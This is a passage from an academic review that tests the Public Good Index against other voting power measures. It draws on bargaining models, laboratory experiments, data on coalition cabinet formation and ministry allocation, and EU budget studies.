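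The strong count has some merit. When parties 1, 2 and 3 pass a bill, the coalition {1,2} already explains why it passed, and adding party 3 does not reveal a second cause. Counting both {1,2} and {1,2,3} therefore seems to count the same contribution twice. But the strong count works less well when a party can win alone. It gives person 1 in the committee a single point for being able to act alone, and gives each of the others a point for every group of three they can join. The others get more points when they need more partners and when those partners are more interchangeable, because there are then more such groups.

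Both counts also treat a party's whole vote as one action. Braham and van Hees consider a river in which one litre of poison is enough to kill the fish. One firm pours in two litres and another pours in half a litre. They treat the poison as five separate half-litres, any two of which are sufficient, so the first firm gets four fifths of the causal contribution and the second gets one fifth, on both the strong and the weak count. If we likewise treated each seat in a parliament as a separate action, a party's causal share would be its share of the yes votes, and Party 1 would have 35 percent after a unanimous vote. Causation is therefore linked to either index only if parties vote as blocs, which is a fair description of many parliaments, but the NESS test cannot establish that they do.

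Holler wrote in 2011 that it was still an open question whether the PGI, the Banzhaf index or some third measure should represent causation. Philosophers disagree on a more basic question, whether one cause can contribute more than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, cite Braham and van Hees among those who think causal contribution comes in degrees.

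## What bargaining models and laboratory games show

A measure of P-power, a party's expected share of a prize, should follow from a model of how parties bargain. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the leading model for legislatures in 1989. Experimenters have tested it and several looser forms of bargaining by having people divide real money under weighted voting rules.

### The Baron-Ferejohn model

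The parties have a fixed sum to divide, and the bargaining works as follows:

1. A random draw picks one party, which proposes a division.
2. The parties vote yes or no, without amendments.
3. If the yes votes reach the quota, the division takes effect. If not, a new draw picks the next proposer and the process repeats.

Suppose five parties have one vote each, an equal chance of proposing and no cost of delay. If a proposal fails, each party can expect a fifth of the money from the next round, so it accepts any offer of at least a fifth. The proposer needs two other votes. It offers a fifth to each of two parties, keeps three fifths and gives the remaining two parties nothing. (This solution assumes that parties do not reward or punish one another for earlier rounds.)

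In general, the proposer must offer each partner what that party could expect if the proposal failed, and it chooses the cheapest set of partners that completes a majority. It has no reason to pay a party whose votes it doesn't need, so minimal winning coalitions form. This supports Holler's focus on these coalitions, but only because each extra partner would take money from the proposer.

The model still does not lead to the PGI, as an apex game with five parties shows. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, analyse the rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], where a majority is either the large party with one small party or all four small parties. Each party's chance of proposing matches its share of the votes, which is 3/7 for the large party and 1/7 for each small one. The expected shares turn out to be the same numbers:

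- When the large party proposes, it buys one small party for 1/7 and keeps 6/7.
- When a small party proposes, it can buy the large party for 3/7 or the other three small parties for 1/7 each. Both options cost 3/7, so it keeps 4/7 either way. In equilibrium it chooses the large party a quarter of the time.

The large party's expected share is therefore (3/7 × 6/7) + (4/7 × 1/4 × 3/7) = 3/7. Competition keeps the share at this level because if the large party required more than three small parties combined, small proposers would avoid it and its expected share would fall. If it required less, they would always choose it and its share would rise.

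Only minimal winning coalitions form in this equilibrium. Each of the four pairs forms one time in seven, and the coalition of the small parties forms three times in seven, so every party is in the winning coalition 4/7 of the time. If we gave each member a full point, as the PGI does, but weighted the coalitions by these probabilities, all five parties would score 20 percent. The PGI gives the large party 33.3 percent because it weights all five coalitions equally.

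### The nucleolus

The expected shares of 3/7 and 1/7 are also the nucleolus of this game. The nucleolus is the division of the prize that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is the amount it could win on its own minus the amount its members receive.

In the three-party parliament [51; 45, 35, 20], any two parties can win the whole prize. An equal division gives each pair two thirds, so each pair has a complaint of one third. Any other division gives some pair less than two thirds, which makes the largest complaint bigger. The nucleolus therefore gives each party one third.

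In the apex game, suppose the large party gets x and the four small parties split the rest equally. The small parties could together win everything, but they receive 1 − x, so their complaint is x. The large party and one small party together receive x + (1 − x)/4, so their complaint is 3(1 − x)/4. Raising x increases the first complaint and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 3/7.

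Fréchette and colleagues cite a general result from 2001 by the economist Maria Montero. If the parties' chances of proposing are proportional to their bargaining power, their expected payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model are also proportional to it and coincide with the nucleolus. The assumption about proposing therefore already contains part of the answer. The apex game needs a less precise assumption. If the small parties have equal chances of proposing, the same calculation gives the large party 3/7 whenever its own chance is no more than one half, because the small parties adjust how often they choose it.

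Elsewhere the right to propose can matter a great deal. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) applies the model to the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community, giving all six members the same chance of proposing. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, but it still expects 4.8 percent of the prize because it proposes one time in six and can then keep two sevenths.

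The table compares the nucleolus with the two indices, in percent, for the apex game and for the parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]:

| Measure | Apex game: large party | Apex game: each small party | Party 1 (35 seats) | Party 2 (20 seats) | Each 15-seat party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | 33.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Nucleolus | 42.9 | 14.3 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 60 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 11.7 |

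The nucleolus gives party 2 twice as much as a 15-seat party. If each partner must receive its share, party 1 has to give party 2 the same amount as two small parties combined, and the members' shares add up to the same total in all five minimal winning coalitions. The nucleolus does not reproduce the PGI's ranking of party 2 below the small parties.

A different procedure can favour the large party even more than the Shapley-Shubik index does. In the demand model that Fréchette and colleagues compare with Baron-Ferejohn, parties speak in random order and each demands a share for itself, until the demands of some majority add up to no more than the prize. In the apex game, the large party is in the winning coalition 97 percent of the time and always gets three quarters of the prize when it is, so its expected share is 73 percent.

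### Apex games in the laboratory

The experimental studies of apex games and new members do not report the PGI, so the PGI values below come from counting each game's minimal winning coalitions.

Fréchette and colleagues ran the five-party apex game at Ohio State University. Groups of five subjects divided $60 in each of ten rounds, and the experimenters paid out one round at random. Thirty newcomers played under Baron-Ferejohn rules, and 15 experienced subjects came back for another session. The results for rounds that ended in a minimal winning coalition were, in percent:

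| | Prediction | Newcomers | Experienced subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large player's share when proposing | 85.7 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| Large player's share as a small player's partner | 42.9 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Small proposers who chose the large player | 25 | 70.4 | 73.5 |

If the large player made three sevenths of the successful proposals, in line with its chance of proposing, these figures imply that its average share was about 52 percent among newcomers and 49 percent among experienced subjects. Both averages lie between the nucleolus and the Shapley-Shubik index, and well above the PGI's 33 percent.

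The large player gained less from proposing than the model predicts because subjects turned down offers they considered too small. In a version with equal votes, $12 should have been enough to buy a vote, but subjects rarely accepted it. A proposer could earn the most by offering about $17.57, and the average offer was $17.75.

Fairness may also explain why small proposers chose the large player so often, since one person can be satisfied with a smaller share than three. To check this, Fréchette and colleagues let the large player keep only a third of its winnings, as if it had to share them with two party colleagues. Large players then held out for more than 70 percent as partners, and small proposers chose them only about 40 percent of the time. These two changes nearly cancel out, and the same calculation gives the large player an average of 49 percent among newcomers and 50 percent among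 experienced subjects.

Another 30 newcomers played the apex game under the demand rules. Every minimal winning coalition that formed included the large player, whose share averaged about 64 percent, close to its Shapley-Shubik index. Which measure fits best therefore depends partly on the bargaining procedure, although the PGI is furthest from the results under both procedures.

Montero, Possajennikov and Sefton (2011), in *The Market Value of Votes*, measured the value of a large voter without any bargaining among the voters. Two subjects played lobbyists who wanted opposite results. They had equal budgets and divided them among the voters at the same time, without seeing each other's offers. Each voter, played by the computer, went to the higher bidder, and the lobbyist with a majority of votes won 50 pence. Each pair of subjects played 45 rounds. The large voter's value is its average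 share of the lobbyists' spending, in percent:

| Small voters | Units in each budget | Pairs of subjects | Large voter's average share | PGI | Nucleolus | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 33.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 17 | 42 | 33.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 57 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 16 | 48 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 60 |

At least 56 of the 58 pairs spent more than a third of their money on the large voter. When the game had a fourth small voter, the large voter's share of the money rose by 12 percentage points with the small budget and 6 with the large one, although its PGI is the same in both games.

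The lobbyists often tried to buy more votes than they needed, and did so in about a third of cases when they had budgets of five units. This can be sensible, because a lobbyist who bids for only a bare majority loses if the rival outbids them for one of those votes. The lobbyists chose these larger coalitions deliberately, so Holler cannot attribute them to luck.

### Adding a member

A harder test for an index is whether it can predict how payoffs change when the rule changes. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, used three rules for dividing 120 points:

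- Veto game, [5; 3, 2, 2]: nothing passes without the three-vote player, who needs one partner.
- Symmetric game, [4; 3, 2, 2]: any two players can win.
- Enlarged game, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]: a fourth player joins. The three-vote player can win with either two-vote player, and those two can win with the newcomer.

The 160 subjects, students at the University of Nottingham, played ten rounds each in changing groups and roles. Any of them could put a proposal on the table at any time, and the first proposal to reach the quota took effect. Drouvelis and colleagues later repeated the three games under Baron-Ferejohn rules with equal chances of proposing, again with 160 subjects. The table shows average points per round, with the average for the last four rounds in brackets:

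| Game and player | PGI | Nucleolus | Shapley-Shubik | Free proposals | Baron-Ferejohn rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: three votes | 60 | 120 | 80 | 80.6 (91.1) | 69.5 (78.7) |
| Veto: two votes | 30 | 0 | 20 | 19.7 (14.4) | 25.2 (20.6) |
| Symmetric: three votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.2 (47.2) | 41.4 (40.8) |
| Symmetric: two votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36.9 (36.4) | 38.9 (39.6) |
| Enlarged: three votes | 34.3 | 40 | 50 | 59.7 (68.9) | 52.8 (51.0) |
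| Enlarged: two votes | 34.3 | 40 | 30 | 27.3 (25.1) | 29.8 (30.6) |
| Enlarged: newcomer | 17.1 | 0 | 10 | 5.6 (0.9) | 7.6 (7.7) |

All three measures correctly predict that the two-vote players gain when the newcomer ends the other player's veto. Their predictions differ for the move from the symmetric game to the enlarged one. The Shapley-Shubik index predicts that the three-vote player gains, the nucleolus predicts no change, and the PGI predicts a loss. In both experiments this player gained more than 11 points, a statistically significant rise.

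The PGI also gives the three-vote player and the two-vote players the same score in the enlarged game, because each belongs to two of the three minimal winning coalitions. In both experiments, however, the three-vote player earned more than the two-vote players in all eight independent sets of subjects, partly because the coalitions did not form equally often. If they had, the three-vote player would have been in two thirds of the minimal winning coalitions that formed, but it was in 94 percent under free proposals and 85 percent under Baron-Ferejohn rules.

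The Shapley-Shubik index does not fit the results exactly either. With free proposals, the three-vote player in the enlarged game earned significantly more than any of the measures predicts. Under Baron-Ferejohn rules, the payoffs in this game were closer to the Shapley-Shubik index than to the model's equilibrium of about 45 points for the three-vote player, 30 for each two-vote player and 14.5 for the newcomer.

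The PGI fits the results best in the veto game under Baron-Ferejohn rules, where the three-vote player's average of 69.5 points is about as close to the PGI value of 60 as to the Shapley-Shubik value of 80. But this average includes early rounds, in which subjects often split the points equally. In the last four rounds, the player averaged 78.7 points, close to 80.

With experience, subjects also learned to leave out surplus members. With free proposals, the share of groups that agreed on a minimal winning coalition rose from 46 percent in the first round to 85 percent in the last. Under Baron-Ferejohn rules, it rose from 35 to 90 percent. Holler is therefore right that people tend to form such coalitions, at least when they are dividing money, but his index fails here because of how it counts them.

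The symmetric game tests whether having more votes misleads players when it gives no advantage. With free proposals, the three-vote player earned on average about nine points more than the others. The difference was significant over all ten rounds but not over the last four. Under Baron-Ferejohn rules there was no significant difference, and players with three votes did not demand more before accepting an offer than players with two.

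Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) confirmed the basic findings of Montero, Sefton and Zhang with new data. They also gave players preferences about whom to join in a coalition, and found that even small changes in these preferences significantly altered the players' shares, an effect that an index based only on votes would not capture.

### Bargaining by chat

In another experiment, Geller, Mustard and Shahwan (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, let subjects with different numbers of votes talk freely as they bargained in supervised online chat rooms. They found that two standard power indices reflected voting power, while other indices and the players' shares of the votes did not. The paper's keywords list the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston and Burgin indices, and the first two are presumably the standard ones. The keywords do not include the PGI, so the result cannot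 be counted against it.

*Focused power* (Geller, Mustard and Shahwan, 2013) describes an experiment in which groups of six divided a fixed sum by majority rule. The researchers used the subjects' opening proposals to estimate how far obvious divisions and the effort of bargaining affected the result. After they removed these effects, earnings averaged 1.033 times the Shapley-Shubik values. This is a close fit, but it applies to adjusted earnings, not to the amounts subjects agreed on. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average ratio.

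Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, compared the Shapley value with the nucleolus in groups of three who had five minutes to chat. One player was essential, because the others could earn nothing without that player. If the essential player could earn 90 with one partner and 100 with both, that player would get 63.3 under the Shapley value and 90 under the nucleolus. The PGI does not apply here because this is not a voting game.

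Lu and Stancsics varied how much a pair could earn. The essential player's share rose when the pair could earn more, as the nucleolus predicts, but neither measure closely matched what players received. Many groups split the money equally, and the results looked like a mixture of equal splits and the nucleolus. A player who added nothing to any coalition received a fifth of the total on average, although both measures give such a player zero. Lu and Stancsics also found evidence against linearity, the axiom about adding games together that Shapley's uniqueness proof relies on.

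An older experiment, by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth in 1977, gave the Shapley value more support. An essential player needed either of two interchangeable partners, as in the veto game. According to Lu and Stancsics, the payoffs were close to the Shapley value, which gives the essential player two thirds, whereas the PGI gives one half. More communication reduced the essential player's payoff. This may help explain why Lu and Stancsics found more equal divisions, since their subjects could write whatever they liked.

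### When the prize is a public good

In all these games people compete for money, and what one person gets another cannot have. Holler says the PGI was never meant to predict how such money is divided. The results therefore count against the PGI as a measure of P-power but do not test it as a measure of influence over a shared policy.

*Reformulation of Public Help Index θ Using Null Player Free Winning Coalitions* cites Bertini and Stach's view that the PGI concerns the production of public goods, not their consumption. Experiments on threshold public goods come closest to this situation. Each player decides whether to contribute, and everyone enjoys the good if the contributors form a winning coalition.

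Suppose each player would rather contribute than go without the good, but would rather not contribute if others provide it. In a minimal winning coalition, every member is needed to produce the good, so no one can withdraw and still enjoy it. Outsiders have no reason to join because they already enjoy the good without contributing. In any other winning coalition, at least one member could withdraw and still enjoy the good. The minimal winning coalitions are therefore exactly the stable sets of contributors that produce the good. This is a better argument for Holler's decision to count only minimal winning coalitions than assuming that the prize is reserved for members, because it holds even though outsiders also enjoy the good.

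But it changes what the count means. In the five-party parliament, if each of the five minimal winning coalitions were equally likely to produce the good, party 1 would pay four times out of five, each 15-seat party three times and party 2 only twice. Since all of them would enjoy the good every time, party 2, which has the lowest PGI, would be better off than any other party. The raw count would measure how often the others can leave a party to bear the cost, which is closer to measuring a burden than power.

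The same problem arises in the laboratory. In one experiment, groups of four needed three contributions to produce the good, and in one version a particular player's contribution was indispensable. That player has a PGI of 33.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for each of the others, and a Shapley-Shubik index of 50 percent, compared with 16.7 percent. About 80 percent of the indispensable players contributed, and they ended up worse off than the other players. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of power when the prize is a public good, whichever index is being tested. A fair test of the PGI would have to let players with different aims negotiate over a common policy, and then measure how far each player moved it.

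## What cabinets and budgets show

When an election leaves no party with a majority, bargaining determines which parties enter the government and what each of them gets. An index could explain one of these outcomes without explaining the other. The ministries a party receives are a share of a prize, so their allocation is a test of an index as a measure of P-power. Entry into government is closer to the influence over shared policy that Holler wants the PGI to measure, and it was the first outcome he compared with the index.

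### Which parties enter government

In his 1978 study of Finland, Holler compared the parties' index scores for the previous 30 years with their record of taking part in government. Some larger blocs of parties had lower PGI scores than smaller ones, so he switched to the normalised Banzhaf index, which seemed "more adequate in the context of this analysis". He recalls switching because of these reversals, not because the PGI matched the record of participation poorly. The episode is therefore weak evidence about which index better predicted Finnish governments.

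Holler thought that the distribution of seats might explain patterns that observers usually attributed to ideology. The left-wing SKDL and the Conservatives both seemed to him to be victims of how the seats happened to be distributed. This is hard to establish in Finland, because ideology and the president may also have affected who governed. The party furthest to the right and the party furthest to the left never governed together, although each joined some coalitions. According to *Finland Forming and Managing Ideologically Heterogeneous Oversized Coalitions*, a new government needed the president's approval, and presidents often influenced the choice of individual ministers and sometimes appointed caretaker cabinets of civil servants. As late as 1987, President Mauno Koivisto overruled a coalition of the Centre Party and the conservative National Coalition because he preferred one of the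 National Coalition and the Social Democrats. The record of participation alone therefore doesn't show whether a party was left out of a government because of the distribution of seats, ideology or the president's wishes.

*Beyond Seat Share* (Samoilova, 2026), a master's thesis submitted at the University of Tartu in May 2026, tests the PGI on many more governments. It covers 626 elections in 37 democracies between 1945 and 2023 in which no party won a majority. Samoilova counted each party once per election, which gave 4,939 observations, and calculated the Banzhaf, Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices for each. About 30 percent of the parties joined the first cabinet after the election, and 36 percent joined some cabinet before the next one.

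She used logistic regression, which estimates each party's probability of entering government. One version uses only the party's share of seats, another only its index score, and a third uses both. The third matters most, because it shows whether an index adds anything to what seats already predict. Samoilova judges the improvement in four ways:

- The pseudo-R² measures how far a model improves on one that gives every party the same probability.
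- A likelihood ratio test checks whether chance alone could explain the improvement.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) falls if the improvement is large enough to justify an extra variable. A fall of more than 10 counts as strong evidence.
- The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen party that entered government above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

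For the first cabinet after each election, the results are:

| Measure | AUC on its own | AUC together with seat share | Gain in pseudo-R² over seat share | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat share | 0.789 | | | |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.026 | −144.8 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.025 | −139.4 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.731 | 0.787 | 0.002 | −4.4 |
| PGI | 0.698 | 0.788 | 0.001 | +6.0 |

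(The thesis prints the Deegan-Packel change in BIC as an increase, but the two values it comes from, 5,118.4 and 5,114.0, show a decrease.)

The Banzhaf index does best on all four criteria, with the Shapley-Shubik index just behind. The two have a correlation of 0.995 in this sample, so the small gap between them means little. The PGI comes last on every criterion except the AUC when used together with seat share, where Deegan-Packel is lower by 0.001. The PGI is also the only index whose contribution fails the likelihood ratio test (p = 0.113).

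The order is much the same for parties that joined any cabinet during the term. Adding the Banzhaf index lowers the BIC by 173.4 and raises the AUC from 0.795 to 0.800. Adding the PGI lowers the BIC by only 0.7 and reduces the AUC to 0.792, although it now passes the likelihood ratio test.

Adding even the best index, Banzhaf, to seat share does little to improve predictions of which parties enter the first cabinet. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one party that entered and one that did not, seat share alone ranks 789 correctly, and seat share with the Banzhaf index ranks 797 correctly. The PGI alone ranks only 698 correctly. It is also the index least like seat share, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.91 for Shapley-Shubik. No party in the 626 parliaments has a PGI above one third, even though some held nearly half the seats.

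### Why the PGI predicts entry poorly

Samoilova blames the restriction to minimal winning coalitions. Real cabinets often include surplus members, she argues, so an index that ignores such coalitions misrepresents how parties form governments. But a surplus member also gets no credit for a coalition under the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, so none of the four indices would reflect parties entering government as surplus members.

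Another possible cause, based on her figures, is that cabinets made up of many small parties seem to be rare. Coalitions of this kind raise small parties' PGI scores most. If eight parties were equal in size, a minimal winning coalition would need five of them, and the PGI would give it five points, against two for a coalition of two. The 1,490 entries into first cabinets amount to only about 2.4 parties per cabinet, in parliaments with an average of eight parties, though some of these cabinets were minority governments, which are smaller than any winning coalition.

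The thesis also tests the PGI in a form that does not quite fit the outcome. If all minimal winning coalitions were equally likely to govern, a party's chance of entering government would be the fraction of those coalitions it belongs to. The PGI instead divides the party's number of memberships by the total for all parties. With three equal parties, the chance of entry is 67 percent and the PGI is 33 percent. With nine equal parties, any five of which have a majority, the chance is 56 percent and the PGI is 11 percent. The PGI falls by two thirds from the first parliament to the second, but the chance of entry falls by only a sixth. Seat shares and the other indices also add up to one in every parliament, so they have a similar problem, but using the fraction of coalitions would have been a fairer test of the PGI.

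There is also reason to doubt the Banzhaf index's success. For large parties, the index rises faster than seat share, reaching 0.998 for a party without a majority. If the largest party has a special advantage in forming governments, the index will partly reflect that advantage even if it does not measure power correctly. Ansolabehere and colleagues found such an advantage in 36 coalition governments, and the indices cannot explain it because each parliament had three equally powerful parties, apart from any dummies. The largest party led 72 percent of these governments and the smallest led 3 percent. Samoilova did not include an indicator for the largest party, which would have shown how much the Banzhaf index contributes apart from this advantage.

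Her models also treat the 4,939 observations as independent, although parties in the same parliament compete for the same places and reappear at later elections. This makes the p-values and the BIC seem more conclusive than they are. A drop of 145 in the BIC would probably remain after a correction, but the small differences for the PGI and Deegan-Packel might not. The sample includes 308 observations from Switzerland, whose government does not depend on parliament's confidence, and 52 from Cyprus, which has a presidential system.

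One result supports the basic idea behind all four indices. Of 329 parties that belonged to no minimal winning coalition (dummies), only 20, or 6 percent, entered the first cabinet, compared with 32 percent of the other parties. This difference overstates the effect of being a dummy, because dummies are usually small and would enter less often anyway.

### Gamson's law

Parties in a coalition government tend to receive ministries in proportion to the seats they contribute. In 1961 the American sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners would share rewards in proportion to the resources each brought. In a cabinet, a party with 60 percent of the government's seats should therefore get about 60 percent of the ministries. Political scientists have confirmed this pattern so often that they call it Gamson's law.

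An example from Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues, in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, shows how far this differs from rewards based on power. The parliament is [51; 43, 35, 8, 8, 6]. Party 5 is a dummy, and the other four parties form an apex game in which party 1 needs only one partner. (The smallest whole-number weights are therefore 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, not 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 as Cutler and colleagues have it.) If party 1 governs with one partner and they share the ministries in proportion to each measure, party 1 gets the following percentages:

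| Ministries proportional to | Party 1 with the 35-seat party | Party 1 with an eight-seat party |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 55 | 84 |
| Minimum integer weights | 67 | 67 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 75 | 75 |
| PGI | 60 | 60 |

Either of the two partners can give party 1 a majority, so they differ only in their number of seats. Under Gamson's law, the 35-seat party would get 45 percent of the ministries in a coalition with party 1, and the eight-seat party would get 16 percent.

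The Baron-Ferejohn model, in which a randomly chosen party proposes a division, gives another answer. Party 1 should get 80 percent if it makes the proposal and 40 percent if its partner does. In the model, the party that tries to form a government, called the formateur, keeps much more than its proportional share. It has no such advantage if parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats. Paul Warwick and James Druckman named this conflict between the model and proportional allocation the "portfolio allocation paradox".

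Bormann, Golder and Jang's *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?* traces the early evidence to a 1973 study by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin of 12 Western European countries and Israel. Norman Schofield and Michael Laver examined the same 12 countries for 1945 to 1983. Both studies found that a party's share of ministries was roughly proportional to its share of the government's seats, though Browne and Franklin found that small parties got slightly more.

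Warwick and Druckman found that the law still held after they allowed for some ministries mattering more than others. Their 2006 article, as quoted by Cutler and colleagues, concludes that parties' bargaining strengths distort proportionality "only very slightly (or very occasionally)". Being formateur brought a party little extra. Samoilova cites the same article as evidence that pivotal parties receive more than a share proportional to their seats, but that is close to the opposite of its conclusion.

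### Seats or bargaining weights?

Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that these studies had used the wrong measure of strength. They replaced seats with minimum integer weights because bargaining models concern the coalitions a party can complete. They did not use a power index because the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices describe what a party can expect before anyone knows which coalition will form, whereas data on ministries show what parties received after one had formed. In a parliament with three equal parties, for example, a party's expectation of one third is an average over the governments that include it and one that does not.

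They examined 682 observations of governing parties in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. Their first regression predicts a party's share of ministries from its share of all the voting weight in parliament and from whether it was the formateur:

share of ministries = 0.07 + 1.12 × share of voting weight + 0.15 if formateur

A formateur received 15 percentage points more of the ministries than another party with the same voting weight, or about two extra posts in an average cabinet of 15. If the office of prime minister counts as three posts, the bonus rises to 25 points. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts a bonus of about 45 points, much larger than the bonus in this regression.

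When Ansolabehere and colleagues instead used each party's share of the government's own seats, as earlier researchers had done, the formateur's bonus fell to 1 point and the coefficient on seats was 0.79. This version also fits better, accounting for 87 percent of the variation in ministries, compared with 72 percent for the version using voting weights.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first uses shares within the government and the second uses shares of the whole parliament. But Ansolabehere and colleagues also report a regression on each party's share of all seats, which accounts for 78 percent, still more than voting weights do. They prefer weights because bargaining theory calls for them, and they treat seats as an imperfect measure of weights. Starting from the data, one could as easily treat weights as a poor measure of whatever determines ministries.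 Since the formateur is usually a large party, its bonus would then partly make up for size that is not reflected in its weight.

The results from three-party parliaments can be read in the same two ways. The formateur received 63 percent of the ministries on average, close to the two thirds that the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts and well above the half that equal weights would give. But the largest party, which was usually the formateur, had an average of 44 percent of the seats, compared with 39 percent for the second party and 12 percent for the third. If ministries were divided in proportion to seats, the largest party would receive about 53 percent of them in a government with the second party and 79 percent in one with the third. Gamson's law could therefore also produce an average of 63 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index and the PGI assign these three parties equal power, so neither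 can explain the unequal division.

Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu raised a further objection in 2011, which Cutler and colleagues summarise. In the data behind these estimates, all but one of the 250 formateurs were the party of the eventual prime minister. Parties that tried and failed to form a government do not appear, although Belgium needed seven proposals and more than 106 days to form one after its 1979 election. The estimates therefore use the prime minister's post both to identify the formateur and to measure its reward. When Laver and his co-authors corrected for this, the bonus disappeared.

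Cutler and colleagues try to resolve the paradox by predicting together which parties enter government and what they receive. Earlier studies of ministries included only parties that had joined a government, and so left out those that got nothing. Their model covers all parties in 16 countries and has two parts. The first estimates the probability that a party gets no ministries, and the second estimates the share that each remaining party gets. Both use seats and minimum integer weights. Italy provides 22 percent of the observations, so they adjust for countries with many parties and frequent changes of government.

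They conclude that bargaining theory improves predictions of which parties govern, but that governing parties divide ministries in proportion to their seats. This fits Samoilova's finding that adding the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices to seat share slightly improves predictions of which parties enter government. A party's bargaining position may help it enter government without earning it extra ministries.

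### A prime minister's bonus outside postwar Western Europe

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the same few countries. Bormann and colleagues collected three new sets of coalition cabinets and also tested the Banzhaf power index in place of seats. The table shows the coefficients from separate regressions, one with seats and one with the index. Each regression also includes an indicator for the prime minister's party, and the table gives its coefficient as a bonus in percentage points.

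| Cabinets | Number | Coefficient on seat share | Bonus with seats | Coefficient on Banzhaf index | Bonus with Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries, postwar | 344 | 0.83 | −2 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 57 other democracies, postwar | 476 | 0.84 | 6 | 0.56 | 18 |
| Europe, 1919–1939 | 285 | 0.57 | 13 | 0.33 | 22 |
| Indian states, 1977–2019 | 111 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.50 | 20 |

(For the Banzhaf regressions, Bormann and colleagues left out one random party per cabinet, because the last party's share follows from the others. Some cabinets are also missing because the seats of opposition parties are unknown.)

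In the 14 countries that researchers usually study, the prime minister's party does slightly worse than its seats would predict, but the effect is not statistically significant in comparisons within a country or a single cabinet. In other countries, the party does better. The Baron-Ferejohn model therefore looks less mistaken than it did, and theories designed to explain why the party gets no bonus may explain something peculiar to postwar Western Europe.

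With the Banzhaf index, the bonus is larger in all four samples, and in Western Europe it changes from negative to positive. The cabinets are the same apart from the omissions, so the prime minister's party there receives less than its share of seats but more than its share of power as the index measures it. Whether there is a bonus depends on what counts as a party's fair share, and a power index cannot be used to determine that share until it has been shown to measure bargaining strength.

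Bormann and colleagues also fit a model that includes both seats and the Banzhaf index and predicts which party will supply the prime minister. Both measures are positively related to ministries in every sample. In Western Europe the coefficients are 0.54 for seats and 0.35 for the index, which suggests that power may matter in addition to seats. But they do not fully trust this model, because nothing in the data assigns the office of prime minister independently of a party's other advantages. The estimated effect of holding that office is 1.5, which is hard to interpret because a party's share of ministries cannot exceed 1.

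None of these regressions includes the PGI. They do show that small parties get more ministries than their seats would predict. In the Western European sample, a party with 10 percent of the government's seats receives about 14 percent of its ministries. A simpler explanation than the PGI is that every governing party has to have at least one minister, and one post in a cabinet of 15 is already about 7 percent. Gary Cox describes ministries as a weighted average of seat shares and equal shares. When Bormann and colleagues estimate his model for these countries, seat shares get a weight of roughly three quarters and equal shares roughly one quarter. Unlike the PGI, equal shares depend only on the number of governing parties and not on coalitions that never formed.

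### Why ministries might follow seats

Several theories explain Gamson's law without treating seats as a measure of power. Anna Bassi assumes that parties first bargain over who will be formateur, and in her model this competition removes the advantage of holding the position. Royce Carroll and Cox argue that if allies promise before the election to divide ministries in proportion to seats, each has a reason to campaign as hard as it can, which improves the alliance's chance of governing.

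Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Indriði Indriðason treat proportionality as a convenient rule that everyone can recognise. Coalition talks cover many difficult questions, and agreeing to divide ministries by seats removes one of them. Cutler and colleagues similarly suggest that parties settle policy first, then hand out ministries by a norm because the hard part is over.

If that is right, the number of ministries is a poor test of any power index. Parties with a strong position would use it to get the policies they want and accept the share of ministries set by the norm. Gamson's law would count against every index as a predictor of ministries, including the Shapley-Shubik index and the PGI, but it would not show which index describes influence over policy.

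### Dividing the European Union's budget

The EU budget comes closer to the theory's fixed prize. It consists of money, every member state receives some of it, and the states' votes in the Council of the European Union are set by treaty. In *What determines EU decision making?*, Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén (2004) compared two explanations of how much each country receives. One is that spending follows needs, such as those of a large farm sector or poor regions. The other is that governments use their votes to bring money home. Kauppi and Widgrén measured voting power with the Shapley-Shubik index and attributed at least 60 percent of budget spending to it. When they used versions of the index that allow for countries with similar preferences, the share rose to as much as 90 percent.

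In *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2016), Vera Zaporozhets, María García-Valiñas and Sascha Kurz extended the earlier data and used more advanced statistical methods. They replaced the Shapley-Shubik index with the nucleolus and concluded that it is a good alternative for this kind of division of money. With the nucleolus, power had a smaller role relative to needs than in the earlier estimates. The share of the budget attributed to power therefore depends on the measure of power used.

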